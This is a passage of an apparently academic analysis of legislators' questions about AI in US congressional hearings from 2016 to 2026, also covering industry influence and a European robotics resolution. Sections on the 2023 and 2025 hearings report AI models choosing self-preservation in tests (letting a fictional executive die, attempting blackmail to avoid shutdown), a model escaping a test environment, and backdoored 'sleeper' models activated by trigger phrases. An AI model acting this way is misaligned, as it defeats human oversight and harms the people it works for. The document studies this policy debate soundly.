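Leach has no comparison group either, although her material could supply a partial one. The fourth hearing, on journalism, had witnesses from publishers, broadcasters and a university. The sixth had former insiders, including William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. If senators talked about inevitability as much at these hearings as they did when chief executives were present, the executives were probably not the source. None of the quotations in Leach's analysis comes from either hearing.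 The three ideas may have faded when the companies were absent, which would support her argument, or she may just have found better examples elsewhere.

### Who spoke first

Readers can check what was said at the first three hearings in the official transcripts. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) covers the hearing of 16 May 2023. Two more volumes with the same main title, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) and *Oversight of A.I.* (2025), cover the hearings of 25 July and 12 September 2023, respectively.

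Leach's cancer example is weak evidence of uptake, even though Altman spoke in May and Blumenthal in July. Blumenthal had already mentioned "the promises of curing cancer" in his opening statement in May, before any witness spoke, so he cannot have learned of this hope from Altman's oral testimony. He may still have heard it from Altman, who had submitted a written statement and, as Blumenthal said later in the May hearing, had also talked to him privately. But he could equally have read it in a newspaper, because the idea was so common in 2023.

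Leach quotes Dally's genie metaphor and then writes that Booker invoked the same one, but Booker used it in May and Dally in September. Booker therefore could not have been repeating Dally's testimony. They also drew different conclusions from the metaphor. Booker told Marcus that nobody could put the genie back, and immediately asked for his advice on forming an agency to regulate AI. Marcus answered that "there are more genies yet to come", such as machines that improve themselves, so lawmakers still had decisions to make. Dally used the image to argue that no country or company controlled a chokepoint in AI development and that safety measures would fail without international cooperation.

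The evidence on American values is less clear. In May, Blumenthal said in his opening statement that safeguards could help the country lead in technology and promote its democratic values. Altman then said that developing AI with democratic values required American leadership, and Coons brought up China's values later that morning. Coons could have taken his cue from Blumenthal, Altman or neither. Gupta did not testify until 2024. Leach places Dally's remark about preserving the American lead at the first hearing, but Dally appeared only at the third.

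This table compares some of Leach's examples with other ideas that more than one person used in the three transcripts.

| Idea or phrase | First speaker | Later speakers |
|---|---|---|
| AI may cure cancer | Blumenthal, May | Altman, same day |
| The genie and the bottle | Booker, May | Dally, September |
| AI and democratic values | Blumenthal, May | Altman and Coons, same day |
| Licences for powerful models | Altman, May | Graham, same day; Blumenthal, July |
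| "Precision regulation" | Montgomery, May | Durbin, same day |
| A "perfect storm" of risks | Marcus, May | Blumenthal, same day |
| AI is not neutral | Hartzog, September | Blumenthal, same day |

The last four rows are better evidence of uptake, and their phrases are distinctive enough to trace. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. Within the hour, Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, used her phrase to describe what the private sector wanted. Leach's argument predicts this adoption of a company's term by a senator.

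Blumenthal also took phrases from academics. He began his questions in May by agreeing with Marcus that the country faced a perfect storm. In July the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell compared humanity's response to AI with an out-of-office reply to an email from approaching aliens. Blumenthal said "we have to be back in the office to answer that email". In September he credited Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, with the important thought that AI technology is not neutral.

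Speakers sometimes take phrases from written testimony, as happened at the House hearing of 2018. Hartzog mainly argued in September that audits, transparency and ethical principles were "half measures" that would not protect the public without stronger laws. Before Hartzog had a chance to explain this argument at the hearing, Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, quoted it approvingly and urged the senators to go forward with their own proposals.

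### Where the quotations stop

Leach's quotations from these hearings are almost word for word, but several end just before the speaker turns to the dangers. She quotes Durbin on AI's "enormous" positive potential, but his next sentence was "And then, of course, the danger, and it's profound, as well." She quotes Booker on how technology makes the present the best time to be alive, but he went on to say that what really concerned him was the destructiveness of the technologies of the last 25 years.

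Leach also stops partway through Blumenthal's list of productive uses. In the July transcript, Blumenthal calls them "potentially productive uses", so he kept the qualification. He had opened the same hearing with fears of a system that nobody could switch off. Senators believed in AI's benefits, and few asked for evidence, but these passages don't support the charge that they treated a company's guesses as certainties.

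The most important omission concerns inevitability. In July, Blumenthal said that he did not expect a pause in AI development because the country was in a gold rush, with no rules and few law enforcers. Leach concludes that Blumenthal thought legislation could not slow or meaningfully shape the technology. But Blumenthal was complaining about the shortage of law enforcers and wanted to fix it. Before any witness spoke that afternoon, he had proposed licences for companies doing high-risk AI development, testing by outsiders, and a new body to enforce the rules.

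Leach's narrower claim is better supported. Blumenthal and Booker both dismissed a general pause, and Blumenthal warned in May that adversaries would not wait. However, this was not simply industry's position. Marcus had signed an open letter calling for a six-month halt to training the most powerful systems, but he agreed with Booker that a pause was not realistic. Altman expected that OpenAI would sometimes find something it did not understand and need to stop. Hawley, however, took the idea seriously. He put it to all three witnesses in May and asked Montgomery whether the time would help people develop safety standards.

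### How companies can set the terms

Leach's best support comes from an older debate about privacy. She cites the law professor Ari Ezra Waldman, who wrote in *Industry Unbound* (2021) about more than fifteen hearings that the Senate Commerce Committee held between 2015 and 2020. He writes that at every one, executives of information companies presented privacy as control, meaning that people have privacy if they can choose what to disclose and to whom.

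If privacy is defined as control, a law has done its job when it gives users consent forms, settings and a way to opt out. Companies can comply with such a law and keep collecting data, because most people accept the forms. Waldman also found that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, often deferred in its reports and guidance to what the industry considered best practice. This comes closer to showing that the government accepted the industry's views than his finding about the hearings, which concerns what executives said.

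The AI hearings contain a similar case. In the May hearing, Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, told Altman that people should control their "virtual you". Later, Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked him what a national privacy law should contain. Altman said that this was far outside his expertise, then suggested that users should be able to opt out of having their data used and to delete it easily. Blackburn raised the idea of control before Altman did, but she had sat on the Commerce Committee since 2019 and could have absorbed it there. A test based on one morning's transcript would miss influence that took years to work, which is the kind that interests Leach most.

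Some senators also invited the companies to propose details of the rules. Ossoff asked Altman to "take a stab" at defining what a law on AI should cover. Altman suggested a threshold based on the computing power used to train a model or, preferably, on what the model could do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for a list of OpenAI's proposed safety tests and asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules himself. Altman said he loved his current job but offered to recommend other people. Blumenthal thanked him and Montgomery for "helping to guide what we're going to do", in private meetings as well as in public.

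These requests were understandable because Congress had little technical staff of its own, but they gave the company that a law would regulate the first chance to say where the law should begin. Marcus warned in the same session about regulatory capture, in which an agency ends up serving the firms it oversees. He feared rules so burdensome that only the largest companies could comply. Altman had just named the burden on small companies as a danger and said that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead.

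Executives also had private access to lawmakers during the period of the hearings. Miller (2023) noted in *Transcript* that the September session took place a day before the first of Chuck Schumer's closed forums. Hawley knew that other executives were about to meet in private, and he thanked Smith for answering questions in front of the press.

### What the critics on the panels changed

Each of the first three panels included an academic, and the academics' proposals went further than most companies'. In July, Bengio wanted licences, limits on who could use powerful systems, and an end to releasing large trained models for anyone to download. Russell supported licensing and a national agency. He also asked for a switch that would shut down any system that broke into other computers or copied itself, and for mandatory recalls of systems that broke the rules. He argued that companies would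 have a strong reason to understand how their products worked if they had to withdraw a faulty one until they could prove that the fault would not recur.

At the July hearing, Hawley questioned Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, about Google's stake in the company. He then said that contract workers in Kenya had been paid an average of between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour to screen violent and sexual material for OpenAI, and called the practice "disgusting, immoral labor exploitation". Leach writes that industry's ideas obscured the existing harms of AI, but Hawley raised this one himself, without help from a witness.

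Support for licensing can count as evidence that senators resisted industry or that they followed OpenAI. Blumenthal and Hawley included licensing in the legislative framework they published before the September hearing, and the policy does not seem to favour the companies. But Altman had proposed it first, suggesting in his opening statement in May that models above a certain level of capability be licensed and tested. Lindsey Graham then compared AI systems to nuclear power plants, which need a licence, and Altman agreed that an agency should be able to take a company's licence away.

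The companies disagreed about licensing and the chip supply. Montgomery told Graham that the country did not need a new agency, although she accepted that some AI tools might need a licence. Smith called a licensing regime "indispensable in certain high-risk scenarios", according to the September transcript. Dally accepted that high-risk services could face stricter licensing, but dismissed uncontrollable general AI as science fiction. Amodei told the senators in July that chip production had bottlenecks and that the United States should secure them to keep AI away from bad actors, but Dally, whose company sells the chips, said there was no chokepoint. A senator could agree with industry by accepting either view, so treating industry as if it held one position hides the choices senators made.

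Leach's criticism holds up against the transcripts on two subjects. Marcus mentioned in May that training many separate models would have a huge climate impact, but no senator asked about AI's effect on the environment in that hearing or the next. In September, Hartzog urged lawmakers to "resist the idea that AI is inevitable". He said that when they go straight to guardrails, they fail to ask whether a particular system should exist at all. He wanted bans on emotion recognition, predictive policing, biometric surveillance in public spaces and social scoring. Blumenthal returned to Hartzog's point about neutrality, then asked whether the proposed licensing regime would be enough, and Smith answered. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, soon asked Hartzog about banning deceptive political advertisements outright, the subject of a bill that she and Hawley had introduced that day. The senators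 were willing to ban some uses of AI, but that part of the hearing was mostly about how to manage the technology.

### From licences to "disastrous"

On 8 May 2025, two years after proposing licences, Altman argued against them before the Senate Commerce Committee, where he testified with Smith and the heads of the chipmaker AMD and the cloud computing company CoreWeave. The chairman, the Texas Republican Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be for the United States to copy Europe and require government approval in advance. Altman said it would be "disastrous", but that he would accept a single federal framework with a light touch.

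Altman's two positions seem to conflict. In 2023, he told Kennedy that models should have to pass specific tests before release and that an agency should license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, which amounts to approval in advance. OpenAI's models had become much more capable by the time Cruz questioned him, so by his earlier reasoning the case for licences should have grown stronger. The positions could still be compatible, because Altman had also told Senator Mazie Hirono in 2023 that he wanted licences for the much more powerful systems to come, not for what existing models could do. He had also listed the danger that an agency might slow American companies and let China move ahead. In addition, Cruz described European regulation as heavy-handed in his question, which made it easy to condemn.

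The record cannot show why Altman changed his position. Chinese companies had become stronger competitors, and the new administration favoured lighter regulation. He may have concluded that licences would do more harm than he had thought. He may also have asked for them in 2023 because he expected some form of regulation and wanted to help write it. The hearing also had a different chairman, and witnesses tend to adapt to the chairman.

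The contrast between the two hearings is weak evidence that senators changed their views along with the companies. Cruz was not on Blumenthal's subcommittee or present in May 2023, so his scepticism about regulation in 2025 does not show that he followed Altman in changing position. A fair test has to track the same senators, and Klobuchar and Blackburn would be good candidates because they sat on both committees.

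Blumenthal's and Hawley's positions are easier to trace, and they did not shift with Altman's. In September 2025 the two senators introduced a bill that would require developers to put their most advanced systems through a federal testing programme before deployment. Hawley had never relied on Altman's version of regulation. When the witnesses discussed a new agency in May 2023, he objected that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and proposed letting people who had been harmed sue the companies instead. He made the same argument more than three years later, at the September 2026 hearing, when he cited the shopkeeper's rule that whoever breaks something pays for it.

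## What members asked, from 2016 to 2026

Hawley's position on liability is easy to follow over three years because he kept putting it to witnesses as a question. Members read their opening statements before anyone has testified, so their questions, and especially their follow-ups, are a better guide to what they think.

Four American sessions suggest how the questions changed. The Senate held "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence" on 30 November 2016 and "Rules for Artificial Intelligence", where Altman proposed licences, on 16 May 2023. The House China committee questioned three witnesses about AI and authoritarian states on 25 June 2025. Two House Oversight subcommittees held a roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power" on 16 April 2026.

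In each session, it helps to note the subject of a question, any earlier technology the member mentions, and what kind of thing the member takes AI to be. In nearly every question, the member treats AI as a *tool* that people use well or badly, an *industry* of companies and workers, a *national asset* that one country has and another wants, or an *agent* that may act on its own.

People remember these sessions because one was the first of its kind, one was famous and one was unusual, so they are not a random sample. Different committees held them, and a committee on competition with China will ask about China regardless of how its members understand AI.

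### 2016: clearing the way for an industry

In 2016, Senator Ted Cruz chaired what he called the first congressional hearing on AI. A release from his office, *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, contains his opening remarks and lists the five witnesses: Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and researchers from NASA, a Texas cancer centre and Carnegie Mellon University. Cruz compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, Henry Ford's assembly line, aviation and the internet, disruptions that he said had driven commerce and given consumers more freedom. He cited a forecast by the consulting firm Accenture that AI could double annual economic growth rates by 2035. He mentioned privacy briefly and spoke of "new opportunities" in the workplace, but dwelt on the danger that the United States might lose its lead to China or Russia.

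The members' questions seem to have followed the same lines. According to CRA's *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”* (2016), an account by the Computing Research Association, members seemed particularly interested in removing barriers to innovation and to the adoption of the technology. They noted that technology moves much faster than policy, so now might be the time to study the policies. This is one observer's impression, from a body that represents computing researchers, but it fits Cruz's remarks. On this account, members saw AI as an industry and wanted to know what was holding it back. The phrase about summoning the demon also came up at a Senate hearing that year, so some people there had heard of worse dangers.

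Members still complained in 2023 that policy lags behind technology, but they drew a different conclusion. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, said that Congress could not possibly keep up with the speed of technology and that the country therefore needed a new agency. Durbin added that the founders had designed the Senate to slow things down. When Marcus objected that lawsuits would take too long to prevent many of the harms, Hawley asked whether he really thought they would be "slower than Congress", and Marcus said that in some ways he did.

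### May 2023: a product like social media

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, thirteen senators questioned Altman, Marcus and Montgomery in seven-minute turns. Six of them (Blumenthal, Durbin, Graham, Coons, Booker and the California Democrat Alex Padilla) cited social media as a failure that Congress or the companies should not repeat. Several blamed Section 230, a provision of a 1996 law that protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. Graham described a mother who complains three times that children are using an app to bully her daughter, gets no answer, and cannot sue after the daughter kills herself. He asked the witnesses whether they agreed that nobody wanted to do that again.

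The comparison led senators to treat AI as a consumer product. Blumenthal asked about independent laboratories that would issue scorecards or something like nutrition labels. Graham pointed out that people can sue the maker of a faulty ladder, and that ladders also have to meet standards. Padilla said social media companies had spent too little on moderating posts in languages other than English, and asked what OpenAI and IBM were doing about those languages. Altman replied that OpenAI had worked with the government of Iceland to include Icelandic.

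Two witnesses objected to the comparison with social media. Altman told Klobuchar that AI was different because a person using ChatGPT works alone and can check or change the text before it spreads. Marcus told Graham that reproducing content is fundamentally different from generating it. Altman's argument gives the user some of the responsibility that Marcus's leaves with the company that built the chatbot. Both still said that companies should answer for harm, and neither claimed that Section 230 protected OpenAI.

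Some senators drew on their own experiments with chatbots. Blumenthal opened the hearing with a recording of remarks that ChatGPT had written, read in a clone of his voice that software had made from his floor speeches. Blackburn had asked ChatGPT for a song in the style of the country singer Garth Brooks. Hirono's staff had asked for a song in the style of the Korean band BTS and a speech in her style about abortion rights, and she joked that the speech almost made her wonder why she needed staff. Klobuchar's office asked for a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Bloomington, Minnesota, and the tweet sent voters to 1234 Elm Street, an address ChatGPT had made up.

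The outputs that Blackburn and Klobuchar had seen in the experiments led them to ask about specific harms. Blackburn asked who owns an AI-generated song and how OpenAI would pay the artists whose work it used. She reminded Altman of Napster, the music-sharing service that had cost musicians a lot of money. Klobuchar asked what OpenAI would do about false information on polling places.

Trying a chatbot can also mislead. Blumenthal had asked ChatGPT why it chose its themes, and it cited his record on consumer protection and civil rights. He called this "apparent" reasoning "pretty impressive". But a chatbot's explanation of its own output is more generated text and may not describe how the program produced the first answer. The word "apparent" suggests he knew this.

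#### Altman's worst fear

In 2023, Senator Blumenthal recast an unfamiliar danger as a familiar one. He quoted an old statement in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs". Blumenthal said that effect was his own biggest nightmare and asked Altman what his was.

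Altman answered the part about jobs, saying he expected GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to eliminate some jobs entirely and create better ones. He said people should think of it as "a tool, not a creature", good at tasks rather than whole jobs. Montgomery talked about training workers. Marcus then said he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never said what it was. Blumenthal invited Altman to respond. Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would cause significant harm to the world, and that if the technology went wrong it could go "quite wrong".

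The words Blumenthal quoted don't easily support his reading, since a wave of unemployment does not threaten humanity's existence. Unemployment is something a senator from a state with many workers might fear, and his reading turns a claim about an agent into a claim about an industry. A topic count would record the passage under jobs. Only Marcus's interruption shows in the transcript that the witness and the senator had been talking about different things.

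No senator asked that day whether a system might act against its makers' wishes. Kennedy came close when he joked about a "berserk wing" of the AI community that might kill everyone, but he was describing people using AI to kill. Graham asked whether a drone could select a target itself. Altman said this should not be allowed but, when Graham repeated the question, admitted it could be done. Near the end, Blumenthal asked Marcus how soon self-aware systems might be usable, and Marcus said he had no idea.

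The witnesses raised the subject more directly. Altman told Kennedy that one safety test checks whether a model can copy itself and escape "into the wild". Kennedy asked him to send the information and did not pursue the point. Hawley later listed the harms he had heard about as lost jobs, invasions of privacy, manipulation of behaviour, manipulation of opinions, and damage to elections, and asked whether he had missed anything. Three years later, one of OpenAI's models escaped a test environment.

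### June 2025: a national asset that might misbehave

At the 2025 hearing of the House Select Committee on the CCP, fourteen members, seven from each party, questioned three witnesses in five-minute turns. The witnesses were Mark Beall; Thomas Mahnken, who heads a defence think tank; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. According to the transcript, all fourteen members asked at least one question of Clark, the only witness from a company that builds AI models. Several asked him what Congress should do about chips, power stations or workers.

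Eleven of the fourteen representatives named China or its ruling party during their turns. Only four of the thirteen senators had mentioned China in 2023. The committee's name explains much of the difference, but the senators had also asked what AI companies might do to Americans, while the representatives asked what the United States needed to stay ahead. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chaired the hearing, asked how important it was to stop Chinese companies from getting advanced chips illegally. Beall said smugglers had taken more than 100,000 of them to China despite export controls. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked Clark for the one thing the country was failing to do to win. Clark answered "power", then added computing resources and government expertise in safety standards.

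Members attached this race to causes they already supported, much as German parties had done in 2018. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, said that China had added more than 400 gigawatts of electricity capacity in 2024 and the United States only about 50. He asked Clark whether it was wise to repeal clean energy tax credits during an arms race. Clark estimated that the AI industry would need 50 gigawatts by 2027 but declined to discuss particular power sources. Moran agreed that the grid needed more power and said he did not mind where it came from. Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, asked whether letting states keep regulating AI would hold the country back. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, argued that states should keep that power while Congress did nothing.

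#### Four questions about loss of control

Four members, two from each party, asked about AI systems that might act against people's wishes. Krishnamoorthi asked Clark about an experiment in which Anthropic created an AI called Alex and told it that a man named Kyle wanted to replace it. He asked whether it was correct that Alex chose to save itself when it had the opportunity to let Kyle die. Clark said that in extreme test scenarios models sometimes take such actions. "So the answer is yes", Krishnamoorthi said. He already had the answer and wanted Clark to confirm it on the record. Moments earlier he had asked whether Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, could guess what a person had left out of a diary. He said he knew it could, because Clark had told him in an earlier meeting about trying it with entries Clark wrote after his child was born. In this case, the transcript shows that a member's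 question came from a private conversation with a company.

Moran gave the fullest account of how he thought AI worked. In older software, he said, a programmer wrote each rule, whereas an AI system effectively writes its own rules from the question it is trying to answer. This is a fair layman's description of machine learning. He added that AI systems would soon be able to do their own research and development, sometimes in ways that people can't control. Then he asked how the United States could best "harness" this ability while keeping it from the Chinese.

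It is odd to want to own a process that people can't control. Clark replied that nobody would want an AI system to design its own successor if it occasionally tries blackmail. Moran also asked what red line the Chinese must not cross. Beall answered that the danger starts when a system can build its successors, and he did not limit this to Chinese systems. Moran said he absolutely agreed, but he still treated the issue as a contest between nations. He compared the moment with the time when the United States established itself as a superpower, and repeated that the country had to win the race.

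Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked what would happen if China, Russia or the United States lost control of an advanced AI system, and whether this could create an independent AI that every country would have to contend with. No other question that day treated an AI as a party separate from all governments. She had used up her five minutes, so she asked for written answers, and nobody discussed the question aloud.

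Most of the hearing was about chips, energy, jobs and China, and ten of the fourteen members did not ask about machines escaping control. A passage in thezvi's blog post calls the hearing the most serious congressional discussion of AGI in history, which may be true of the best exchanges.

### One exchange, coded in full

Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked the other question about control. He said that Clark's newsletter had described a model trying to avoid being turned off by its chief engineer, and that the model had tried blackmail using damning information it made no effort to verify. He stressed that this was an experiment. He said he did not claim to be an expert but was disturbed by the idea that his computer could turn on him and use his banking data. He asked, "Should I be worried, and if not, why not?"

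Clark told him not to worry, because American companies do this research and publish it. The severe risks, he said, could come from Chinese models, whose behaviour nobody outside would know about. Dunn asked whether the Chinese AI could go into a "sleeper mode", acting one way for six months and another way afterwards. Clark said Anthropic researchers had shown that a developer can hide such behaviour in a model until a particular word or phrase triggers it. One of his teams, he added, would need about a month to test a model for it. "I am not sure I feel a lot better", Dunn replied. He then asked Mahnken what terrible mistakes Congress might make, and what might be dangerously destabilising in Chinese AI.

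| Dunn's question | What he takes AI to be | What he asks for | Where the idea came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should I be worried that my computer could turn on me? | Agent | Expert judgment | Clark's newsletter |
| Can Chinese AI change its behaviour after six months? | Agent or sabotaged tool | Confirmation | Clark's previous answer, possibly staff notes |
| What mistakes might Congress make? | National asset | Advice | Not stated |
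| What is destabilising in Chinese AI? | National asset | Advice | The hearing's subject |

The second row is the hardest to code. Dunn's phrase suggests an AI that decides to lie low, while Clark described people planting a hidden instruction in a model. One coder could reasonably record an agent and another a tool that somebody has tampered with. Dunn may have thought of the question on the spot, since he added "The Chinese AI" at the end, as if to fit it to Clark's last answer, but staff could also have prepared a question about sleeper agents in advance.

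Dunn's opening question meets most of the conditions for inferring a belief from a transcript. He named his source, admitted his limits and asked something he did not seem to know the answer to. He also began by attributing the behaviour to "ChatGPT 4, Claude", treating two rival companies' products as one, a mistake that an aide writing the question would probably have corrected. His remark about not feeling better shows that he had listened to the answer and was not satisfied with it.

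Dunn's understanding of the experiment was accurate in outline but left out the conditions. As Clark had testified, Anthropic's researchers had made the model an assistant at a fictional company and let it read emails. The emails implied that it would soon be replaced and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Dunn applied the threat to his own computer, where there might be no such executive and no plan to replace anything. He was still right that a system had acted against a person to avoid being shut down, which is the part that matters for policy.

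The sequence also shows how a witness can redirect a member. Dunn first asked about a model built by Clark's company, Anthropic. After Clark answered, Dunn asked only about Chinese AI or mistakes by Congress. Clark had good reasons for his answer, since Anthropic had published the experiment and outsiders know less about Chinese models. But a researcher who coded only the most common subject in Dunn's turn would record China and miss that he began by asking about an American product.

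Researchers could apply the same scheme to hundreds of hearings with a program that separates questions from answers by the speakers' names, but it would miss errors in this transcript that a person reading for meaning would catch. The reporter printed one of Beall's answers under the name of the South Dakota Republican Dusty Johnson, so the program would record Johnson as answering his own question. The transcript also quotes Clark as saying that a triggered sleeper agent might write "in secure code", when he almost certainly said "insecure code", which means the opposite.

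### April 2026: a roundtable without a transcript

A roundtable is less formal than a hearing, and the committee may never publish an official transcript. The questions from the April 2026 session come from a news report that both Rep. Min's office and SecurityWeek published, and the organisers' purpose comes from their announcements. A reporter chooses the most striking questions, so the report probably makes members seem more worried than they were.

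Eric Burlison of Missouri and William Timmons of South Carolina, the Republican chairmen of the two subcommittees, said they looked forward to hearing how AI could "promote American dominance" and what Congress could do about strains that hinder growth (Rep. Burlison's office, 2026). In his opening statement, Burlison urged leaders to embrace AI and said it could transform manufacturing, agriculture, health care and defence (House Oversight Committee, *Burlison Opens Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence and American Prosperity*, 2026).

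Robert Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, one of the invited speakers, calls AI a general-purpose technology and an important American industry in his *Comments to House Oversight Regarding AI and American Power* (2026). He says that if productivity grew one percentage point a year faster than expected, the US economy would be 22 percent larger by 2045 and the annual deficit $640 billion smaller. The 22 percent comes from compounding an extra 1 percent a year for twenty years. It shows how much the extra growth would add to the economy, but not whether AI will produce that growth.

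Members of both parties asked about harm instead. Timmons, one of the chairmen who had spoken of dominance, asked whether it should be illegal for AI systems to use a person's likeness to make pornographic images. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, was alarmed that federal workers might be putting sensitive government data into chatbots. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, raised the Trump administration's use of AI in the war with Iran, as well as the technology's energy use and effects on the climate.

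John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that an AI system might stop American forces from taking lethal action because the model had reached a conclusion about what was "moral". Graham's 2023 question about drones reflected the opposite fear, that a machine might choose to kill without a person involved. Both imagined the machine making the decision. McGuire's fear would have made little sense to someone who thought of AI as a tool, because tools don't make moral judgments. It also differs from the fear of a rogue AI in films, since the system he described would disobey orders on moral grounds.

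### Earlier technologies and their lessons

Members who had never studied AI could still compare it with something they knew. The comparison often contained the policy they wanted.

| Earlier technology | Speaker | Lesson for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly line, aviation, internet | Cruz, 2016 | Disruption brings growth |
| Social media | Durbin and five other senators, 2023 | Act early this time |
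| Printing press or atom bomb | Hawley, 2023 | People will decide which it becomes |
| Nuclear power | Graham, 2023 | Require a licence |
| Railroads | Welch, 2023 | Create an independent commission |
| Cars | Booker, 2023 | Give several agencies a role |
| Manhattan Project | Torres and Nunn, 2025 | Get there first |
| Social media | Moulton, 2025 | Do not stop states from acting |

Speakers in both transcripts compared AI to nuclear technology but drew nearly opposite lessons. In 2023 they used the comparison to argue for restraint. Graham wanted something like the commission that licenses nuclear plants, Coons spoke of non-proliferation, and Altman cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent for global rules. In 2025, Torres wanted the country to pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that raced Nazi Germany to build the first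 atomic bomb. The Iowa Republican Zach Nunn called AI the Manhattan Project of his generation.

Torres questioned his own comparison, asking Clark whether it was "a false analogy". Clark said it partly was, because private companies had built the most advanced AI, but that the project had been right to keep its essential resources in the United States. When Moolenaar asked what the Cold War could teach about controlling technology, Mahnken said export controls had slowed the spread of nuclear weapons because the knowledge involved was well defined and few people had it, but he did not think they would be enough for AI. Beall drew his lesson from nuclear energy. He said lax rules may have led to an accident, after which the country regulated so heavily that it lost access to nuclear power. He argued that modest federal rules now might prevent a similar overreaction to AI.

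Speakers also drew different lessons from the history of cars. Booker said in 2023 that cars had solved New York's horse manure crisis but then killed tens of thousands of people a year, so several federal agencies now regulate them. He added that most industries resist reasonable rules, such as seat-belt laws. Two years later, Johnson asked Clark whether getting safety right would slow the country down. Clark said that seat belts and airbags had enlarged the car market because people buy cars they trust, and that AI companies could compete on safety in the same way. Booker's account supports a law, while Clark's suggests that firms will make their products safer in order to sell them.

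Johnson told Clark, "I want to believe you are right", then asked Mahnken, who said that too much emphasis on safety would "absolutely" reduce speed. Johnson now had two expert opinions and could keep the one closer to his original view. An analogy helps a member quickly grasp a new subject, but it settles little when another speaker can draw a different lesson from the same history.

### What lasted and what was new

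Jobs came up in all these sessions, but members' tone changed. In 2016 Cruz spoke of opportunities and productivity. In 2023 Blumenthal feared the loss of millions of jobs, and Hawley told Montgomery that IBM was potentially laying off 7,800 people because of AI. In 2025 the questions about workers came from Democrats. Shontel Brown of Ohio asked which sectors and communities were most at risk, and Ro Khanna of California asked whether the government should change the tax code or create jobs for young people, as President Roosevelt had done.

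Clark recommended starting with better data from AI companies about how people use their products. Khanna replied that data was fine and asked for other ideas. Beall then said he feared a future in which people are "not just unemployed, but they are unemployable". Tokuda cited a possible loss of 10 to 20 percent of white-collar jobs and said Brown had brought it up, but Brown's remarks include no such figure.

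Members also remained concerned about US leadership in AI and about China. Cruz's 2016 warning about ceding the lead could easily have been made at the 2025 hearing or in the announcement of the 2026 roundtable. Leach's idea that members learned AI nationalism from company witnesses in 2023 is hard to reconcile with Cruz expressing much of it seven years earlier, before any witness had spoken. He could, however, have taken it from the newspapers he quoted or from companies in private.

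Concern about chatbots and children was newer, and few members raised it. Marcus told senators in 2023 about a chatbot that seemed to have played a role in a suicide, and another that had coached someone posing as a 13-year-old to lie to her parents. No senator asked him about either case, though Ossoff did ask Altman how children use ChatGPT and warned him to act on the issue early. In 2025 Krishnamoorthi reported that his staff had asked two chatbots for a blog post promoting anorexia or bulimia as a healthy choice. Claude refused, and the Chinese model DeepSeek wrote it. He used the result as evidence against China, so a question about teenagers became one about national rivalry.

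Questions about loss of control changed most. They were almost absent in May 2023, but by July Blumenthal was talking about a system that nobody could switch off. By June 2025 members of both parties could cite published experiments and asked about them. The four sessions date the change only roughly, and they don't show how common such questions were at other hearings in the same months.

British evidence also suggests that the subject came up before the American hearings. The House of Commons science committee studied robotics and AI in 2016, when its main concerns included skills, bias in automated decisions and research funding. In January 2023, four months before Blumenthal asked Altman whether he had meant jobs, the Oxford researcher Michael Cohen told the committee's inquiry into the governance of AI that superhuman AI could kill everyone. MPs returned to AI safety in December 2025,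 in a debate without witnesses in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber.

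## From hearings to draft laws

A question to a witness is usually recorded only in the transcript, but legislatures publish a law's drafts, proposed amendments and final text, which a researcher can compare line by line. To trace an idea into law, the researcher looks for it in testimony or expert advice, then in a later draft, and then in the text that passed. Distinctive wording makes the idea easier to trace at each stage, as it does in tests of uptake.

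Three matches in the right order still don't prove that the witness was the source. The drafter may have taken the idea from an older bill, a lobbyist, another government or a colleague who had held it for years. Similarly, if an expert objects to a clause and a later version omits it, a member with a different complaint may have removed it.

A text's legal force also matters. An article of a law binds people, but a *recital*, an opening clause that gives the reasons for a European text, has no binding force of its own. A European Parliament resolution is usually only a request.

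### A draft that began with Frankenstein

The best documented case is a resolution on robots, because the European Parliament published almost every stage of it. Its Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group on robotics and AI in January 2015. In May 2016 Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg Social Democrat in charge of the text, presented a draft titled *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016). The draft asked the European Commission to propose a law, because the Parliament cannot propose laws itself. The committee wrote that it had included important contributions from experts of very diverse backgrounds, but it did not record who had suggested what.

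The first recital mentioned Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion, the sculptor of Greek myth who fell in love with his statue, the Golem of Prague, and Karel Čapek, the Czech writer whom it credited with the word "robot". Čapek himself gave the credit to his brother Josef. Another recital raised the possibility that AI would surpass human intellect within a few decades and, if nobody prepared for it, threaten humanity's control of its own creation and "the survival of the species". A third applied Asimov's Laws to the people who design, make and operate robots, "until such time, if ever, that robots become or are made self-aware".

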